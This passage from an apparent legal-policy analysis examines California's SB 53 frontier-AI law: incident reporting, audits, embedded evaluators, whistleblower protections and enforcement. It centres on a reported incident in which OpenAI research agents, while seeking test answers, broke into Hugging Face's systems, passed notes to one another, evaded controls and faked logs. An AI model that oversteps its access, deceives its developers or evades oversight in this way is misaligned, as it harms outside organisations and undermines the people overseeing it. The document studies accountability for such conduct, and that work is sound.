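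The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply because the act gives no baseline for measuring a material increase. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Such agents could plausibly have done very serious damage if they had attacked a hospital network or a payment system instead. But the agents were looking for test answers, the harm was limited, and OpenAI deactivated the research model afterwards. A court would also need evidence that both the model and its training met the act's definition of a frontier model.

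So the case for a report was stronger than OES's short answer suggests, though OES's position is defensible. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their findings, when much of the evidence of deception was not yet public. An OES spokesperson correctly told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state, but that doesn't explain why the deception category did not apply.

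The act does not make OES's opinion binding on a court. The attorney general, who investigated the incident and later sued OpenAI, can disagree with OES about whether the company owed a report.

#### When did OpenAI discover it?

If the incident was reportable, the deadline is also uncertain. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the incident at Hugging Face, the company had until August 4. Counting from the June 27 alert, it had until July 12, when the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems. Counting from the late-May observations, the deadline would have been in June.

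The act does not define "discovering" or explain whose knowledge counts. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen some of that communication in May. If discovery requires senior staff to understand what happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report. New York's reporting period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes such a delay harder to justify.

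A court might also treat the early signs and the July break-in as separate events. The notes that agents left for one another in May might not have demonstrated much catastrophic risk, even if the agents were evading controls.

#### What the state does not learn

OpenAI published a lot about the incident, but SB 53 did not clearly require it to publish anything. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack. If it had not noticed the attack, the public might never have heard of the incident. Hugging Face could have used the public side of the OES portal, but on July 16 it did not yet know whose models were responsible.

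At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" and called this the primary problem with the act. Because the reports are confidential, an outsider who hears of no incidents cannot tell whether a company had none, reported them privately, or did not report them.

Publicizing an incident can lead other developers to discover their own. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that OpenAI's announcement had prompted the company to search about 141,000 of its test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations after an evaluation environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. A confidential report from OpenAI to OES would not have prompted that search unless OES had warned other developers. Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier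 model. SB 53 encourages reports about such models but does not require them.

Speaking publicly also creates a legal risk for a company. OpenAI's accounts of the incident are subject to the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can compare them with internal records. A company that decides an incident is not reportable and never mentions it avoids this risk, because it has made no statement to check.

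### How the reporting duty shrank

California's legislature considered a much wider definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzes the July 2025 version of the bill and amendments Wiener had agreed to. The committee's September 2025 analysis describes how he had since narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

| Event | July 2025 draft, with agreed amendments | September 2025 version, later enacted |
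|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer, outside a test for it | Always reportable | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
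| A model reaching one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |

Under the July draft, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Hugging Face incident was not reportable. Property damage of any amount would have been enough for a loss-of-control report, and the deception category had no catastrophic-risk condition.

The rule in the last row of the table might have alerted the state to GPT-5.3-Codex, which had a High cybersecurity rating, in February 2026, months before the hack. Even if OpenAI had objected that the rating was only a precaution, the rule would have given the state a reason to ask about the safeguards.

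The July draft would also have sent incident reports directly to the attorney general, while the final act sends them to OES. The draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal-use risk on their websites, but the final act requires only confidential summaries.

One argument for a narrower definition is that OES could otherwise have spent much of its time on trivial events, such as small losses of control that damaged some property. But the legislature could have excluded those events without requiring that someone be hurt, for instance by making any unauthorized entry into another organization's systems reportable. The business groups also objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, though the option to amend a report partly addresses this.

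### OpenAI's request to cover models in training

OpenAI proposed something close to this on August 21, 2026, when its global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal security controls.

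This definition would cover the Hugging Face hack without any argument about deception or injuries. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to hear it from OpenAI.

Monitoring alone would not have prevented the hack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27, almost two weeks before the agents began to break into outside systems, but staff let the test continue. To change that outcome, a new rule would need to require specific action after an alert, such as stopping the test or notifying the state within a set time. Because the proposed definition concerns third parties, a report might not be due while agents are still confined to the developer's own network, when there is most time to intervene.

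The main objection to the proposal is that it would burden OpenAI's rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, the CEO of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the cost of extra staff, technology and internal reviews could protect established companies from newer ones. OpenAI itself wrote to Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". It has also said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

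Kimura's objection depends on whom the rule would cover. SB 53's computing threshold already excludes most small and early-stage companies, because developers at that scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the findings in the July 2025 draft. The legislature could exempt others by limiting the duty to large frontier developers, as it did with most of the act. The objection would be stronger if California later lowered the threshold. Kimura also accepted that the proposal might be both good for OpenAI and necessary for safety.

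The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. The Assembly committee's website lists an *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* for October 27.

### What an audit adds

A wider definition would produce more reports, but developers would still decide whether to file them. Independent audits depend less on the developer's judgment, because an auditor examines a company's records whether or not the company believes something has gone wrong. The auditor can also compare what staff did with what the company promised in its safety framework. In OpenAI's case, an auditor with access to security alerts could have asked why the June 27 alert did not stop the test, or why one team's observations in May did not reach the people handling the July 5 incident.

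The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required annual audits by independent third parties. The committee compared relying on self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Auditors would have received all the information they needed to judge whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough to support any meaningful conclusion. Developers would have had 30 days after the audit to send the attorney general a high-level summary.

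The audit requirement would not have begun until 2030, because the committee accepted that there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards for their work. Even so, the bill no longer contained it by September. If the requirement had survived, it would not have produced an audit in time for the Hugging Face incident, but it would later have given the attorney general a regular source of evidence.

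Illinois has gone further by requiring major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The first audits are due in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could also help enforcement in California. If an auditor found that a developer had not followed a framework it also uses in California, that state's attorney general would have a good starting point for an investigation, provided the office had access to the finding.

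California returned to the issue of AI audits on September 9, 2026, when the governor signed two bills described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither bill requires frontier developers to be audited.

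The two laws address the shortage of trustworthy auditors that worried the committee in 2025. If California later decides to require audits, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them. Until then, a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to hire an auditor.

Audits also have limits. An annual audit may come long after a dangerous test, and an auditor who checks compliance with a framework cannot do much if its commitments are weak. The July draft would have required auditors to judge whether the framework was clear enough, which would have helped with vague wording but not with weak commitments.

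### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that six METR staff members had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

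OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organizations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

These evaluators may learn more than OES does, because they can see how a company works from the inside, while OES receives a short statement and a summary. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their authority, because an examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. METR has no such powers, and SB 53 does not require Anthropic or OpenAI to keep METR's staff on.

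The outside review of the Hugging Face incident shows how an agreement can limit what reviewers examine. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, examined the models' behavior and published their own report on August 26. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although its staff had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted on August 26 that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

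The review therefore produced valuable evidence about the models, including the faked logs that are relevant to the deception category. It produced much less evidence about the company's own conduct, which the attorney general would have to prove in court. "There’s an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it," Calvin told Mission Local. OpenAI's employees are best placed to answer that question.

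## Whistleblower channels

SB 53 does not let any California authority routinely inspect laboratories, so the attorney general depends heavily on people who work in them. For example, before the Hugging Face break-in, only OpenAI's employees could have told the state that staff had let an evaluation continue after an alert.

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on an early version of California's expert report, describes whistleblower protections as a "light-touch" measure that helps governments enforce the law and learn about risks. California now has two such protections for AI workers. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protects covered employees of frontier developers. The older section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who report a violation of the law.

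SB 53 also broadened the protection of section 1102.5 without amending it. Large frontier developers now have a legal duty to follow their safety frameworks, so section 1102.5 protects employees who report a breach, which they could not count on before 2026.

### Who is a covered employee?

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities and excludes a recruiter, but many other jobs are harder to classify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the example of information security staff. A broad reading would include them and perhaps a substantial share of a laboratory's workforce, while a narrow one might include only the safety team, or only its specialists in catastrophic risk. Courts may have to decide how broadly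 to read the definition.

The wording of the whistleblower chapter supports including security staff, because it defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting rules do. Developers must report unauthorized access to model weights to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) only if it results in death or bodily injury. The whistleblower chapter also covers access that results in property damage or loss, and the model does not have to exceed the 10^26 computing threshold. Someone protecting weights from theft is therefore managing the risk of a critical safety incident even if a theft would only cost money.

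But this wider definition affects only who is protected and does not add to what they may report, because the chapter uses the term "critical safety incident" only to define covered employees. If thieves copied a model's weights and caused nothing worse than financial loss, the developer would not have to report the theft to OES. An employee who told the attorney general that the company had not reported it would need some other ground for protection, such as a breach of the security practices in the company's framework.

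Section 1107.1 applies to frontier developers of every size. The state cannot fine a smaller developer for lying about catastrophic risk, but the section still prohibits the developer from punishing a covered employee who reports the lie.

### What the employee must believe

AGORA's copy of the act gives a covered employee two grounds for a report. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of the following:

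- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, incidents or truthful statements.

The employee does not have to be right, and a report of danger does not have to involve anyone breaking the law. Protecting reports of danger when no law has been broken is new in California. The governor's expert group had pointed out that releasing a model without following the company's safety policy might be risky but legal, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports about more than lawbreaking.

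SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers has drawn opposing criticisms. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that the act's threshold for catastrophic risk is arbitrary and too hard to prove. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the harm must come from a single incident, so a model that threatened hundreds of people separately might not qualify. Business groups complained that the terms were too subjective and wanted a clear line between what an employee may and may not report.

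Luskin somewhat overstates the burden, since an employee needs reasonable cause for the belief and does not have to prove that a catastrophe would follow. Her list of critical safety incidents also omits the deception category, which does not require harm. But an employee deciding whether to risk a career would still have to estimate the size of an unprecedented accident, which few people can do with confidence.

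Where a violation exists, reporting it is much safer for an employee than reporting a danger. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test required by its framework does not need to estimate how many people might die as a result. Employees therefore have a stake in how precisely the framework is written. If it commits the company only to "appropriate" mitigations, an employee will struggle to identify a breach and may have to rely on the danger ground instead.

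### Who may receive the report

Section 1107.1 protects an employee's disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee can go to the state without first raising the matter internally.

SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), although OES receives the companies' own incident reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees can still report a violation to OES under section 1102.5, which covers any government agency. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53's whistleblower section clearly protects a report to OES about a danger that breaks no law, and neither expressly protects a disclosure to the press, even when the danger is imminent. SB 53 also does not define "federal authority",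 and the term may not include members of Congress.

SB 53 bars developers from using a policy or contract to stop covered employees from making these reports. The older law, quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, prohibits a "rule, regulation, or policy" that silences employees but does not mention contracts. Including contracts matters because, as Luskin notes, restrictive agreements are a documented practice in the industry. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, for instance by posting a notice at work or by sending a written notice every year and having employees acknowledge it.

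### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and violations anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses of wrongdoing.

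The quarterly reports make it harder for bad news to stop at middle management. They also create a record that could help the attorney general show when a company's leaders learned of a problem, or that a reassuring public statement was not made in good faith. But they are too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after a team first saw the message board, so a disclosure in late May might not have reached the directors in time.

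Employees can use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that something is wrong, but section 1107.1 protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for the belief. An employee with an honest but weakly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company fired them.

The Institute for Law & AI expects companies will often be able to work out who made a report, especially if only a few people have access to the channel. SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the person. It also does not specify who should run the channel, so a company could assign it to its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

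### The attorney general's hotline

Covered employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which is open to anyone with information about possible violations of state or federal law. The attorney general refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, according to *Whistleblowers Are Protected* by the California Labor Commissioner's Office.

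The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) cites a Labor Code provision that requires officials to keep the identities of hotline callers and their employers confidential, but only during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI's criticism that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements is therefore not quite right about the hotline. The law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, though the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the security risks. Employees also have reason to worry about other states, since Alabama has demanded the names of staff who raised concerns.

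SB 53 does not require the attorney general to investigate a report and sets no deadline for replying to one. If an employee reports a danger but no violation, the attorney general may also lack a clear legal basis to intervene. The report could still alert other agencies or lead the legislature to change the law, but the employee would take a personal risk without knowing whether anyone would act.

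### Remedies for retaliation

Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only the attorney general can enforce the rest of SB 53. Section 1107.1 helps employees who sue.

**Burden of proof.** The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons unconnected with the report. A vague account of poor performance is unlikely to be enough.

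**Injunctions.** An employee who faces retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order to stop it before the case is decided. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding whether an order is just, the court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal.

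If an employee sues and wins, a court can order the company to pay their reasonable legal fees. Without this, few employees could afford to sue a company that can spend millions on its defense.

Very little of this is new for employees who report violations. The same burden of proof has been in the Labor Code since 2003, as Justice Kruger explains in the California Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that employees suing under section 1102.5 already had the same rules on injunctions, and the legislature added attorney's fees in 2020. Since 2024, the law has also presumed retaliation when a punishment closely follows a report, unless the employer rebuts this, according to a guide by the employment lawyer Kyle Smith (2026). SB 53's main contribution is to extend most of these remedies to covered employees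 who report a danger that breaks no law.

Section 1107.1 does not mention back pay, reinstatement or damages, so it is unclear what employees can recover under it. Luskin expects this to cause further litigation. Under section 1102.5, an employer may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. SB 53 lets employees combine remedies from different laws, so a covered employee who reports a violation can use both sections. One who reports only a danger cannot rely on section 1102.5 and would need a court to read damages into section 1107.1 or allow a common-law claim for wrongful dismissal.

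The civil penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is only $10,000, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide to California employment law by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million cover only violations of its disclosure rules. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for stronger protections, calls the $10,000 penalty insufficient and notes that frontier AI employees often earn mid-to-high six figures. But high pay also makes private lawsuits a greater threat, since a year's lost pay could cost the company many times the penalty.

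### How narrow is the protection?

Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The most important amendment removed protection for large developers' contractors, whom an earlier version of the bill had covered along with employees. The September 2025 committee analysis acknowledged that the change left out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

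Luskin also objects that the act leaves out company employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. But section 1102.5 still protects those employees when they report a violation, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation, such as an engineer who will not write a false statement in a system card, and those who give evidence to a public body's investigation. The protection for giving evidence could matter to OpenAI staff whom the attorney general's office wants to question.

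| Who reports | Protection for reporting a breach of SB 53 | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Right to the anonymous channel at a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes, under both sections | Yes, under section 1107.1 | Yes |
| Other employee | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No | Not guaranteed |
| Independent contractor | No | No | No |

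The criticism is therefore only partly right about employees. Most of them are protected when they report a breach of SB 53, provided they have reasonable cause and report it to a permitted recipient. They are not protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, which could matter a great deal because developers choose most of their own commitments. An engineer outside the safety team who believed the company had set its "acceptable" level of risk far too high would probably have no violation to report.

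Business groups argued that SB 53 unnecessarily rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. They called existing law robust, citing the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions, and warned that a special standard would cause confusion. Much of the new chapter does repeat existing law, but section 1102.5 would not have protected even a safety researcher who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law.

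The case for excluding contractors is much weaker. Frontier companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so they include some of the people most likely to notice a breach. Outside evaluators also lack this protection. For example, SB 53 would not stop Anthropic from ending METR's access if METR's staff reported the company to the attorney general, although the agreement between the two organizations might.

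#### One breach, two witnesses

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help build biological weapons before staff use it widely. A manager cancels the test to meet a deadline, and the company then writes in its system card that the test took place. A safety researcher employed by the company and a red-teamer who is an independent contractor both see the manager's message cancelling the test. Each sends a copy to the attorney general.

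The company has probably broken SB 53 twice, by failing to follow its own framework and by making a misleading statement about it. The attorney general can use either copy of the message as evidence.

Two weeks later, the company fires the researcher and ends the red-teamer's contract. The researcher is a covered employee and had good reason to believe a violation had occurred. She can sue under both sections and ask for an order restoring her job while the case continues. The short gap between her report and her dismissal helps her claim, and the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

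The red-teamer has no claim under either section. He could argue that he was an employee, which the Institute for Law & AI considers possible for contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts. Otherwise, SB 53 offers him only the public side of the OES portal, which accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A canceled test is not a critical safety incident, and using the portal would not protect his contract, so he might reasonably decide to say nothing.

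If the company had neither promised the test in its framework nor lied about it, the researcher would have to rely on the danger ground. A software engineer who reported the same message would lose the protection that section 1102.5 gave him in the original example.

### New York's general law

The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no whistleblower protection for employees and no anonymous internal channel, though it preserves people's rights under other laws. Published summaries differ on whether the act protects whistleblowers. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists a ban on retaliation, and the California committee's analysis from September 2025 mentions protections for employees and contractors, but both were published before the amendment of March 2026.

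The most important of those is section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which is in some ways better than California's AI-specific chapter. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects current and former employees and individual independent contractors. They may report a suspected violation of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. They can report to any public body, including Congress, the state legislature, the attorney general or the Department of Financial Services.

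Before going to a public body, however, they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. Exceptions include cases where there is an imminent and serious danger, or where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The red-teamer in the example could probably have relied on the second exception if he had worked in New York, because it was the manager who canceled the test.

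New York spells out the remedies more fully than California. A court can order reinstatement, lost wages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was willful or malicious. Section 740 protects more people than California's law, but their cases are harder to win because the employer does not have to meet the clear-and-convincing standard. A court can also order an employee whose case had no basis to pay the employer's legal fees.

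### The European Union

In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool that lets people who work with AI providers report suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to the AI Office. They can remain anonymous and still receive updates and answer the office's questions. California's SB 53 requires only one anonymous channel, which the developer runs.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects whistleblowers from retaliation. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to reports about breaches of the act. People who used the tool in its first eight months could not be sure of that protection.

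The directive covers contractors, former workers and, in some cases, relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers the protection of relatives especially relevant to the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites the directive's deadlines, seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, as a precedent for California. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance when the public interest is in imminent danger.

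The main weakness of the EU Whistleblower Directive in this field is that it works through the national laws of EU member states, while many of the people who build frontier models work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office valuable evidence but would probably have to rely on American law to protect her from being fired.

The Code of Practice could help these employees, because it applies to the company as a signatory. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. But these are examples of how to meet a broader commitment, and they do not give a dismissed employee a right to sue.

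### The federal bill and the first counts

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill most of the gaps in California's law. According to Luskin, the bipartisan bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI sector who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law or that a disaster on a particular scale might follow. The bill would also void agreements that force employees to take retaliation claims to private arbitration, which SB 53 permits. It was still a proposal when Luskin wrote in October 2025, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

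There is no official public count yet of how often employees use California's new protections. Beginning January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized, aggregated information each year about the reports that covered employees make under the new chapter and that the attorney general has reviewed. The requirement does not cover reports from other employees under section 1102.5, tips from contractors or disclosures that stay within a company, so a low figure would not mean that few people had raised concerns.

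## Investigations and lawsuits by the California attorney general

An employee's tip gives the attorney general a reason to look at a developer, but the state can collect SB 53's civil penalty only by suing, and under the penalty clause the suit can be "brought only by the Attorney General". District attorneys, city attorneys and private plaintiffs cannot seek the penalty, so enforcement depends on the priorities and budget of one elected official, currently Rob Bonta.

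### From suspicion to judgment

The attorney general's office sometimes starts with a cease-and-desist letter, which does not compel a company to do anything. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) describes the one the office sent in January 2026 to Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of people without their consent. xAI said that month that it had added restrictions, but Attorney General Rob Bonta kept investigating, saying that stopping "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did."

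The attorney general's office needs a subpoena to see internal records that a company won't hand over. SB 53 doesn't provide subpoena power, which usually comes from a much older part of California's Government Code, beginning at section 11180. That law lets the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit. The attorney general does not need probable cause. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court required only that the agency have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand be reasonably definite, and that the information be relevant.

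If the company refuses or sends very little, the office has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The company can argue in court that the demand is too broad or covers privileged material. A judge can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt.

The attorney general's subpoena power makes SB 53's record-keeping rule more useful, because the office can demand the unredacted documents that developers must keep for five years. But it can't replace routine inspection, since the office has to suspect something before it knows what to ask for. Subpoenas work best when a developer has promised a specific test in its framework, because failure to produce a record of that test is evidence that the developer didn't run it.

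Many investigations of this kind end in a settlement, often a judgment that both sides agree to and a court enters. A settlement can include terms that SB 53's penalty clause does not mention, such as an outside monitor or regular audits, so the state might get more from settling than from winning at trial under SB 53 alone.

SB 53 sets no standard of proof, so the ordinary civil standard would apply at trial. The state would have to show it was more likely than not that the defendant was a large frontier developer and had committed one of the four violations in the penalty clause.

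The attorney general may have only one year to sue for a penalty under SB 53. That is California's general time limit for suits over a statutory penalty owed to the state, and SB 53 does not set a longer one. If a court applied that limit strictly, a claim for the penalty over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex would expire in February 2027.

#### Does the office have the capacity?

In February 2026, Bonta told Reuters that he was "beefing up" in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". The legislature was considering a bill that would require his office to have such a program. By September 30, he was calling the scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority" and "all hands on deck" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

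The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the case against OpenAI in November, lists eight of the office's lawyers below Bonta, a serious commitment to one case. But lawyers cannot judge by themselves whether a laboratory's monitoring was adequate, and the office may struggle to staff three such cases at once.

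### The Unfair Competition Law

SB 53 is not the most powerful law the attorney general can use against a frontier developer. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice, and it covers businesses regardless of their size or how much computing power they use.

A practice is "fraudulent" under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if it was likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive or that anybody relied on what it said. SB 53's rule on misleading statements is narrower. It covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its framework, and it doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly but wrongly described its testing environment as secure might therefore escape liability under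 SB 53 and still lose under the UCL.

The company could reply that phrases like "robust monitoring" are too vague to deceive anyone, or that a blog post about safety research isn't advertising. The second argument is weakened by *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which the California Supreme Court treated Nike's public statements about conditions in its factories as commercial speech, even though they appeared in press releases and letters as well as advertisements.

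The UCL also offers better remedies. A court can issue an injunction, which SB 53's penalty clause does not mention, and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Since 2024, it has also been able to make a company give up its profits when the attorney general brings the case.

Penalties of up to $2,500 per violation can add up to a large total if a court counts many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the UCL and a related law on false advertising. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations, counting each misleading brochure or similar communication separately. If a developer made a false safety claim on its website, a court might count a violation for every Californian who read it, or it might count a single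 violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500.

#### Can a breach of SB 53 support a UCL claim?

A violation of SB 53 can probably support a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), at least when the attorney general brings the case. A practice is "unlawful" under the UCL if it violates almost any other law. Courts call this borrowing, and they allow it even where the borrowed law gives the plaintiff no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking statute after Congress had repealed the right to sue under that statute.

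The word "only" in SB 53's penalty clause restricts who may recover the civil penalty in that section. A developer would cite it against a UCL claim, but such a claim seeks different remedies. SB 53 also states that its duties are cumulative with those under other laws and that it does not limit existing rights or remedies. California's legislature can expressly prevent borrowing when it wants to. The state's consumer privacy law, for example, bars people from using it as the basis for private suits under other laws.

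The developer's better argument is that preserving existing remedies is different from adding new ones. Before 2026 nobody had a remedy for a breach of a safety framework itself, so there was arguably nothing to preserve. A court could also conclude that the legislature deliberately chose a single enforcer and a modest penalty. This argument is strongest against plaintiffs other than the attorney general. District attorneys, the city attorneys of the largest cities (including San Francisco) and private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can also bring UCL cases. If all of them could base those cases on violations of SB 53, the attorney general's exclusive authority to enforce it would mean much less.

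If the attorney general can base an unfair competition claim on a violation of SB 53, that would narrow three gaps in the act. The state could seek an injunction ordering a developer to follow its framework. It would have four years to sue. It could also pursue frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, which have duties under SB 53 but face no penalty for breaking them. Those companies would object that the legislature meant to spare them, but an exemption from SB 53's penalty doesn't permit them to lie.

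### Nuisance, data security and the OpenAI agreement

Public nuisance law covers harm to rights the whole community shares, such as safe streets or clean water. The state has to show that the defendant substantially and unreasonably interfered with such a right, and a court can order the defendant to remove the danger. California used this law against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. They agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after almost two decades of litigation.

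A nuisance suit fits frontier AI in one respect, because it is meant to remove a hazard before it does more damage. But a court may be reluctant to treat a company's software tests as a hazard to the whole community when each known intrusion affected particular systems.

Data-security law fits the Hugging Face incident badly. California requires businesses to take reasonable care of the personal information they hold and to notify people when hackers obtain it. Hugging Face held the data that OpenAI's agents took, so these duties fell mainly on the victim. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. The state's computer-crime statute applies to people who access systems "knowingly", and a prosecutor would have trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

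The state has an additional way to oversee OpenAI, because attorneys general supervise charitable assets and a nonprofit controlled the company. OpenAI therefore needed the cooperation of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. That October, both states agreed to let it turn its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In return, OpenAI made safety commitments. A committee of the Foundation can require safeguards or halt a model's release. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider the company's mission and not its shareholders' profits. Reuters reported that state authorities also told the company that California had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

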